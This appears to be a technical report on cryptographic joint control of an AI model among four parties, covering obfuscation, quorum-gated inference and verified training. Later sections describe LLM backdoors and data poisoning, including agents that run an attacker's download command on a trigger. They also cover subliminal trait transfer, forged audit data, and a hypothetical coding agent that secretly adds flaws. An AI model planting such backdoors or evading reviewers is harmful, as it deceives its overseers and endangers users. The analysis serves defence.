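To keep a model under joint control, threshold keys and MPC need enough parties online for each computation. With obfuscation, the parties could instead just approve requests. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but hides how it does so. A, B and C could then let D run a program that contains the key to the encrypted model and works only on requests that a quorum has approved. D would be unable to extract the key, even with the whole program.

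An obfuscated program hides its inner workings but still runs as it is and gives a readable answer. Encryption alone cannot do this. A program encrypted in the ordinary way must be decrypted before it can run, and a machine that uses homomorphic encryption produces encrypted answers.

Ordinary code scrambling also leaves a program usable. Programmers rename variables, add fake branches or translate the code into instructions for an invented processor. These tricks slow down a reader, but nobody has proved that they hide anything. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues propose models that anyone can download but only paying users can run. They expect a dedicated team to break even very advanced scrambling eventually.

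### Why no method works for every program

Ideally, having the code would be no more useful than being able to run it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, call this a virtual black box. Let O(P) be the obfuscated version of a program P. For every efficient test T that reads O(P), there must be an efficient simulator S that can only run P on inputs of its choice, such that

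|Pr[T(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ ε

where ε is negligible for large programs. Both T and S return a single bit, so this version asks the obfuscator to hide only yes-or-no facts about P. Even that is impossible for all programs.

The proof starts with two programs that share two long random strings, α and β:

Lock(x) = β if x = α, and 0 otherwise

Tester(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise

Suppose D receives obfuscated versions of Lock and Tester. D runs Tester on Lock and gets 1, because any working version of Lock turns α into β, however well it is obfuscated. If Lock were replaced with a program that always returns 0, D would almost certainly get 0. D can therefore distinguish the two cases.

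Now suppose D can only send inputs to the two programs and read the answers. Lock returns 0 every time, since D has practically no chance of guessing α. Tester also returns 0, because D cannot give it a program that turns α into β. D cannot tell Lock from the program that always returns 0, so the code reveals something that D cannot learn from the answers.

Barak and colleagues then extend the argument to a single program. If one-way functions exist, some programs have source code that anyone can recover from any working version, but not from the program's outputs alone. The result still holds if the obfuscator has unlimited time or makes occasional errors. Under common assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring, it also covers shallow circuits of threshold gates, which resemble simple neural networks.

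These programs are contrived, so the proof does not show whether a particular useful program can be hidden. However, Barak and colleagues construct encryption and signature schemes that meet the standard security definitions, yet anyone can compute the secret key from any program that encrypts or signs with it. The four parties would therefore need a security proof for the schemes they put inside their program.

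### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a weaker goal that avoids the impossibility result. It requires only that when two programs always give the same output, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. For example, the formulas (x + y)² − (x − y)² and 4xy always give the same answer but calculate it differently. Rewriting both as 4xy would remove the difference, but finding such a standard form for large programs is believed to be infeasible, so iO does not require the obfuscated versions to be identical.

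Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, define it for circuits, which are programs written as networks of logic gates. An efficient randomised algorithm iO must meet two conditions:

- Same function. For every circuit P and every input x, the obfuscated circuit iO(P) returns P(x) with probability 1.
- Indistinguishability. Take any two circuits P₀ and P₁ of the same size that agree on every input. For every efficient test T and every constant c, |Pr[T(iO(P₀)) = 1] − Pr[T(iO(P₁)) = 1]| ≤ 1/λᶜ once λ is large enough.

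Here λ is the security parameter, a number that the builder raises to get more security.

An iO scheme can protect a key in P, although the definition of iO does not refer to secrets. If some equivalent program of the same size does not reveal the key, iO(P) cannot reveal it either, because otherwise a test could distinguish iO(P) from the obfuscated form of that program. If every equivalent program of that size reveals the key, iO(P) may reveal it too.

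Researchers proposed the first mathematical construction in 2013. Attackers broke many of the constructions that followed, or the new assumptions behind them, and each repair tended to invite another attack. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction that is secure if four well-studied assumptions hold. They later reduced these to three:

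- Nobody can efficiently solve large systems of linear equations in which a small random fraction of the answers are wrong.
- Some function stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits.
- Certain related values in groups built from elliptic curves look unrelated.

iO exists for all circuits of practical interest if each assumption holds in a strong form, in which efficient attackers have an extremely small chance of success. However, the construction is far too complex to run, and Jain and colleagues note that a quantum computer would break it efficiently. Rival states that want a model to stay locked for decades would have to take the quantum threat seriously.

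### A program that needs a quorum

The four parties could use an obfuscated program, which we can call the gate, as follows:

1. They encrypt the finished weights and put the hash of the encrypted file on the shared record. D stores the file.
2. When a user asks a question, at least three parties approve it by signing its hash together with the hash of the file. These signatures form the quorum certificate.
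3. D gives the gate the encrypted weights, the question and the certificate. If the signatures are valid, the gate decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns the answer with a signature of its own. Otherwise it returns nothing.

The gate signs its answers so that the others can detect tampering. D can edit its copy or write a different program, but without the signing key inside the gate, it cannot produce an answer the others will accept as genuine.

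iO does not guarantee all this by itself. Take the modest goal that D learns nothing about the weights before the quorum has approved any question. To prove it, a cryptographer would compare the gate with a version that has no decryption key and never answers. iO makes the two look alike only if they agree on every input, and they do not. D cannot forge a certificate, but some strings of bits are valid certificates even if nobody has ever produced them. The real gate would answer if it received one.

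Cryptographers have two ways round this. One is a stronger notion called extractability obfuscation, which requires that anyone who can tell two obfuscated programs apart can also find an input on which the programs give different outputs. D cannot find a valid certificate, so it could not tell the gate from the empty version. But there are reasons to doubt that any method achieves this for all programs.

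The other is a signature scheme whose public keys can be replaced by fake ones that look genuine but for which no valid signatures exist. With fake keys for A, B and C, no quorum certificate exists, so the two programs agree on every input and iO applies.

Once the quorum has approved some questions, the parties want D to learn the answers and nothing else about the weights. This requirement is close to virtual black-box security, so they would need a proof for their specific program. They would also need to prove that D cannot reverse-engineer the gate and make it sign false answers.

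### Set-up, copies and outputs

Whoever builds the gate chooses its keys and could keep them. If D builds it, a zero-knowledge proof can show that D obfuscated the agreed source code, but D still knows the keys. The parties would have to generate the keys and run the obfuscator under MPC, so that the only output is the finished gate. They need to do this only once, but MPC adds its own overhead to the obfuscator's.

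D can also make copies. If the rule allows 1,000 answers and the gate keeps count, D can save a copy at the start and go back to it after the thousandth answer. The count therefore has to be kept where D cannot reset it. The parties can number each approval on the shared record and refuse to sign the 1,001st. The certificate must cover the whole input, including any random seed, so that reusing it only repeats an answer D already has. A secure chip with a counter that only goes up would also work, but the parties would have to trust the chip.

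Counting on the record requires three parties to approve every question. They only have to sign a hash rather than take part in a long computation, but the gate saves them less work than it first appears to.

The parties also cannot recall a copy of the gate. If an intruder steals B's signing key, the parties can replace the key on the record, but D's old gate will still accept the stolen key. Requiring the gate to check the latest record does not help, because D can give it an outdated one. Threshold shares are better in this respect because the parties can refresh them, which makes old stolen shares useless as long as the parties delete their own old shares.

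A hidden program's answers may reveal the function it computes. If the program computes 3x + 5, its answers at 0 and 1 are 5 and 8, and anyone who knows that the function is a straight line can work out the formula from them. A language model is much harder to reconstruct, but D could train a copy on many approved answers. Cheng and colleagues estimate the cost of copying as the price per query times the number of queries, plus the cost of training. At one cent per query, ten million queries would cost $100,000, which might deter a small company but not a state.

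### Witness and functional encryption

The parties may be able to use witness encryption instead of hiding a whole program. Witness encryption locks a message with a puzzle, such as a sudoku, instead of a key, and anyone with a solution can read the message. In the shared project, the puzzle could be to present three valid signatures on "release model 7", so nobody would have to guard a decryption key.

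Jain and colleagues describe witness encryption as a special case of iO in which the builder obfuscates a program that outputs the message when it receives a solution. The basic guarantee covers only puzzles that have no solution, so signatures cause the same difficulty as in the gate. Witness encryption also works only once, because after the release D has the complete weights and no rule applies to them.

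Functional encryption gives finer control because the holder of a master key can issue a key for one function F. Anyone with that key can compute F(x) from an encrypted x but learns nothing else about x. For example, A could encrypt its training documents, and D could receive a key that reveals only how many of them a filter flags. The parties would have to split the master key, because whoever holds it can issue a key that reveals everything. Ordinary functional encryption does not hide F, but the parties have no reason to hide a filter they have agreed on.

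Cheng and colleagues judge that practical functional encryption supports only a very small set of functions and does not scale to large models. The threshold decryption described earlier can release a file using ordinary cryptography, as long as three parties are available.

### How close implementations are

*Idea* (2015), an early benchmark, implemented the 2013 construction and found it far from practical. Efficiency is still the main obstacle. Most recent constructions first build functional encryption and then convert it into iO. To evaluate the obfuscated program, the user must run the encryption algorithm again inside the computation for each input bit.

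*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces those repeated encryptions with matrix products. For one standard type of function with L input bits, the older conversion takes at least on the order of L⁵ times as much computation as the decryption step it accompanies. In Diamond iO the ratio is on the order of 1/L². With 64 input bits, and ignoring constant factors, the ratio falls from about a billion to 1/4,096.

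This removes one bottleneck, but a much larger one remains. A June 2026 revision of the paper estimates that the conversion now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total evaluation time. If the conversion took one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 10²⁴ seconds, over two million times the age of the universe. The design also relies on a new assumption that researchers have had little time to attack, but it avoids the elliptic-curve groups that quantum computers would break.

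PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, had more optimistic plans for its related project, *Machina iO*. In its May 2026 roadmap, the group planned to obfuscate a program with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of the year, and described this as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale" (a lookup table lists every input with its answer). It rated the roadmap 10 per cent complete. The project relies on further techniques to control the mathematical noise, and these might reduce the cost that Suegami and colleagues estimate.

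Even if the project succeeds, 64 bits would hold only eight letters of text. A certificate with three 64-byte signatures and the two 32-byte hashes they cover takes 2,048 bits, or 32 times as much. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 17,000 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the gate would then have to run a network with billions of weights on it.

Hiding less of the program might help. Theorists can already obfuscate a program so that its size grows with the input but not with the running time. Jain, Jin and colleagues study large programs that are mostly public, with only a small part to hide. The quorum check is small enough to be the hidden part, but the weights are not, if the parties want to keep them secret too. If the parties obfuscate only the check and let it release the decryption key, D can copy the weights the first time the check releases the key.

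Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) avoid the impossibility result by using secure hardware. They describe their system, HOP, as the first implementation of a provably secure virtual black box. A, B and C would have to trust the chip, so HOP has the same weakness as attestation when D owns the building.

### What developers use instead

White-box cryptography is the attempt to hide a key in a cipher's code. Suppose one step of the cipher adds a key byte k to the input x and looks up the result in a public table S. The developer can merge the two into a new table, T(x) = S(x + k), so k no longer appears in the code. But T(0) is S(k), so anyone can look up that value in S to find k. Developers therefore scramble the output of each table and undo the scrambling in the next one, and attackers look for patterns that survive the scrambling.

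Attackers have usually won. According to Jain and colleagues, a 2021 contest received 97 obfuscated programs, and participants broke every one before it ended.

The recording program in *Training Witnesses* depends on this kind of protection. Liu and Sharma put the part that holds its keys in an obfuscated virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the trainer's real one. The program derives each signing key from the one before, so if D extracted a single key, D could sign every later entry. The program also mixes a secret into the hash that selects steps for replay. If D extracted that secret, D could check whether a forged step would be selected and adjust the step until it was not. When the program replays 1 per cent of steps, D's first attempt would avoid selection 99 per cent of the time.

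Liu and Sharma assume a zero-knowledge virtual machine in their security proofs but chose the obfuscated version for speed. That is reasonable for the public leaderboard of research models they built, but A, B and C should insist on the zero-knowledge version or on their own replay.

OML stands for open, monetizable and loyal. "Loyal" here means that the model works only as its owner permits. The user sends the owner an encrypted version of each input and gets back a signature, without which the model is meant to give bad answers. Cheng and colleagues point out that a simple check in front of the model is useless, because the user can delete it. They suggest spreading the check through the network. An ordinary ReLU unit computes max(x, 0), and theirs computes

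max(x, 1 − V)

where V is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if not. With a valid signature the unit works normally. Without one it never returns less than 1, which spoils the later layers. An attacker who finds the places where V enters can set it to 1 everywhere, so the method still depends on scrambling the code.

OML 1.0, the implemented version, is designed to detect misuse, not prevent it. The owner trains secret pairs of phrases and responses, called fingerprints, into each customer's copy, and the customer pays a deposit. If a public service gives the secret response to a secret phrase without having requested permission, the owner can prove which copy it is using and claim the deposit. This method cannot detect private use, and several customers might weaken the fingerprints by averaging the weights of their copies. Checking a fingerprint in public also reveals it, and the customer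 can then filter it out.

### Why the parties might refuse it

These fingerprints are backdoors, and Cheng and colleagues say their method turns data poisoning into a security tool. If D added fingerprints to the shared model, A, B and C could not tell from outside whether a secret phrase made the model output a harmless code word or act in D's interest.

An obfuscated gate has the same problem. D could add a second rule that accepts any request containing a secret 256-bit string, with or without signatures. The gate would behave correctly in every test A, B and C could think of. Like Lock in the impossibility proof, it would do something unusual on an input that nobody else can find. Inspectors normally look for such rules by reading the code, but obfuscation is meant to make the code unintelligible. Kalavasis and colleagues also use obfuscation to hide backdoors in their theoretical language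 models.

A joint build or a proof of correct construction would answer this objection in principle. The parties could read the source code before obfuscating it and then check that the finished gate came from that source. They would still have to trust the obfuscator or the proof software, both of which are complicated enough to contain mistakes or planted flaws. A party can therefore reasonably refuse to run any component it cannot read, especially when threshold decryption on jointly guarded hardware offers similar control with parts that everyone can inspect more easily.

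## What a verified run does not show

Suppose A, B, C and D carry out the shared run with every check in place. They sign one specification, commit to the data, draw the seeds together and verify every step. They then know that

final model = Train(specification, committed data, seeds)

This equation still holds if D's documents contain a backdoor or the specification favours D. A valid proof shows that the agreed procedure was applied to the committed inputs, but the parties need other evidence to determine whether the inputs and the procedure were harmless.

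### How much poison a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text, designed to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

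For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. If D supplies a quarter of that text, about one in 155,000 of its tokens is poisoned. If D's documents are all about the same length, a reviewer who reads 10,000 of them at random has a 6 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. For a 95 per cent chance, the reviewer would have to read about 460,000, which would take more than four years of work at a minute each.

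Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a finished model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well this worked.

However, gibberish does little harm, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. The researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also did not test whether the pre-training backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

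*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a follow-up by Hu, Hu and colleagues from October 2026, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the first stage's text, linking a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, when 0.1 per cent of the first-stage text was poisoned.

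| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in ordinary requests | Rare string that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% of prompts | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor therefore survived clean training in the later stages and grew stronger with model size. But 0.1 per cent of this text is about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts.

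D could easily hide 500,000 documents in its quarter of the data. They would make up about 0.4 per cent of that quarter, so reviewers would come across them often, but the more effective kind read like ordinary technical writing. Both studies planted a fixed response to a trigger, and neither shows that a few hundred documents could make a model pursue D's interests across many situations. The secret loyalties described earlier came from fine-tuning data in which at least 3 per cent of the conversations were poisoned.

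### Forged data that pass an honest audit

D could also use its data to make a bad model look good. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies audits in which a company keeps its model secret and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show how well it scores. The company can cheat if it knows the test data before it commits to the model.

Suppose an insurer uses a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of thresholds, to approve or refuse claims. The auditor's test includes a claim for €500 that the model should approve. The insurer adds this claim to its training data marked "approve", along with claims for €499 and €501 marked "refuse". The tree learns to approve only claims between €499.50 and €500.50. The insurer does the same for every claim in the test. It trains the tree exactly as agreed, so a proof of correct training and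 a proof of the test score are both valid.

In the experiments, the manipulated models scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and, in the worst case, under 30 per cent on fresh data from the same source. A neural network was harder to manipulate, scoring 88.82 per cent on the audit data and 69.83 per cent on fresh data. A similar method made unfair models look fair. Comparing the training data with the audit data did not expose the forgery, because the attacker could add copies of the audit records until standard statistical tests found no difference.

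Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes. Three resisted the attack and three did not. The other three were vulnerable if the auditor used a public data set, as their designers proposed. The cryptography in all nine may be sound, but it certifies a score on one data set rather than performance in use.

The remedy is to change the order of events:

1. The provider commits to the finished model.
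2. The auditor draws fresh test data, independent of the model and its training data.
3. The provider proves the committed model's score on those data.

With n fresh questions, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by δ or more is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

For 10,000 questions and a δ of 2 percentage points, this is about 0.07 per cent. If the parties want an error rate of at most 5 per cent, they can set the pass mark at 7 per cent. A model whose true error rate is above 9 per cent then has at most a 0.07 per cent chance of passing. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

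In the shared run, each party can commit to secret questions before training and reveal them after the final model's hash has been recorded. But D knows its own questions and can train the model on them. If the model answers all of D's questions correctly and 60 per cent of everyone else's, the combined score is 70 per cent. The parties should therefore report a separate score for each party's questions. They also need new questions for every new version of the model, because D has seen the old ones.

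Fresh questions do not reliably reveal backdoors. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including it.

### Data that look innocent

Reviewers can reject only what they recognise. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that training data can pass on a trait that nobody can see in the data, an effect called subliminal learning. They told a language model that it loved cats, asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. A second model fine-tuned on the remaining lists sometimes developed a preference for cats too.

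If D did this with a political preference, A, B and C could read every line and find only numbers. Later experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in two open models using LoRA, which trains small added matrices. The effect was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no effect in a third model, Llama 3.1.

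The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, the trait was a love of wolves, and the original model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After fine-tuning on the numbers, it named them in 50.4 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt.

Pre-training adjusts all the weights, so this channel is probably a greater danger in later training stages that use LoRA. This conclusion calls for caution because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

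A practical defence is to accept machine-written data only if the agreed model produced it from recorded prompts and seeds. The other parties can then regenerate a sample and compare it with the data submitted. Nief and colleagues also cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who removed the effect by excluding from training the tokens on which the two models' predictions differed. To do that, A, B and C would need access to the model that wrote D's data.

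### Defences for contributed data

**Signed provenance** records where each document came from and who vouches for it. A 64-byte signature on each of D's documents would add only about 2.5 gigabytes in the example above. Balan and colleagues describe C2PA, an industry standard that lets a camera sign each photograph. If someone crops the picture, the camera's signature no longer matches. Editing software can sign the new version, but then everyone has to trust that software. Preparing text for training involves many such edits, so the parties should keep the signed originals and include the conversion program in the run specification.

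A signature identifies the source but does not show that the text is harmless. D can sign poisoned text itself, or plant it on a public website for C to collect, in which case the record identifies C as the source. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and that the model DeepSeek R1 learned from it to bypass its safety rules when triggered.

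**Quotas** limit how much each party contributes. They help against a general slant because D can't outweigh everyone else's text, but they do little against a backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents. If D's share fell from a quarter to 1 per cent, it would still have 2.6 billion tokens, over 6,000 times the poison it needs for the gibberish backdoor. The smaller share does make review easier, because reviewers would have to read about 18,500 documents instead of 460,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one.

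The parties can count open data themselves. For private data, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that a LoRA run kept to its quotas. It reports no quota violations and 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per step, or roughly five to nine hours for 1,000 steps. The preprint contains long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, so the parties should want an independent test before relying on these figures.

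**Review and filtering** work best together, with a program rating every document and people reading those it rates worst. Running a model on a text takes about a third of the computation needed to train it on that text. A rating model a tenth the size of the shared model could therefore screen all the data using about 3 per cent of the training computation. In the loyalty experiment, such ratings identified only some of the poisoned conversations, even though they were easy to recognise.

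Hu and colleagues argue that filters must catch almost all the poison. Even a filter that catches 99 per cent might not be enough, because D can send more poisoned documents. D would need to submit 25,000 to get 250 through, which is about one in 1,500 of its documents. That many rejections would at least give the others a reason to investigate D.

**Comparison runs** leave out one party's data to show what difference it made. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, models trained without the poison never issued the planted command, even when the trigger was present. On standard tests, however, the poisoned and clean models scored almost the same, 58.5 and 58.3 per cent for the largest size. This suggests that a comparison run can confirm a suspected trigger but is unlikely to find an unknown one. It is more useful for detecting a general slant, such as a preference for D's products, which appears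 without a trigger.

Leaving out each party in turn takes four runs, each on three quarters of the data, which together need three times the computing of the original run. With models a tenth of the size, the four runs add only about 30 per cent to the original computing. The parties should not shrink the data as well, because a random tenth of the text would contain only about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, too few to plant the backdoor. Small models can also understate the danger, as the results for agents of different sizes show.

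Secrecy weakens most of these defences:

| Defence | What changes if D keeps its data secret |
|---|---|
| Signed provenance | D has to prove that every hidden record has a valid signature. Luck and colleagues suggest this but leave an efficient design to future work. |
| Quotas | D has to prove the count, with the proving times that Akgül and colleagues report. |
| Review by the others | Nobody else can read the documents. |
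| Filtering | The filter has to run on attested hardware or under MPC. At the speed Ma and colleagues measured for MPC, one pass over 65 billion tokens would take two servers more than 300 years. |
| Comparison runs | The others can still question the resulting models, but they need proof that D's data were left out. |

As a workable compromise, reviewers from A, B and C could read D's data at a jointly guarded site without taking copies. If D refuses even that, the others have good reason to leave its data out.

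### The people behind the specification

Someone has to write the specification, and every later check treats it as correct. Suppose D's engineers draft the data filter and include a rule that removes reports of faults in D's products as "low-quality text". If A, B and C sign the specification without noticing this rule, a proof will confirm only that the run applied it to every document.

A quorum of three can include D, so only two other parties need to approve D's draft. If each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking the rule, two reviewers both miss it 9 per cent of the time, and all three miss it 2.7 per cent of the time. The parties should therefore wait for all three reviews before they vote, since a delay before training starts does little harm.

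These figures assume that the reviewers make independent mistakes, which may not be true if A and B hire the same contractor or check code with the same AI system. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in which a compromised coding agent adds subtle flaws to software, but only when it detects signs that the code is American. The supplier of a shared AI system would in effect be another party to the run.

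The evaluations also need human graders, because a program can mark arithmetic but a person has to decide whether an answer about trade policy favours D. The parties can agree on the marking rules and the pass mark before they see the final model. They can also mix its answers with those from a comparison run, so that the graders do not know which answers came from the model that had D's data.

All of this assumes that at most one of the four parties is dishonest. If C and D collude, C can approve D's poisoned data or falsely confirm D's altered steps. They can also sign one history with A and a different one with B, so A and B may each check a valid proof, but for different models.

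Three of the four parties form a quorum, so if three collude, they can approve any specification, control the shared seeds and release any model without the fourth party's signature. If B, C and D show A one run and release the model from another, A's proof is still valid, but only for the model from the first run, which nobody uses.

No voting rule can prevent this, but A can make it harder to hide by publishing the hash of the model it verified and asking outside users to compare it with the hash of the model they received. The parties should also recheck who could compel whom whenever a member's owner, government or main contractor changes. If two of the four now answer to the same authority, the group should pause the run until it finds another independent member.
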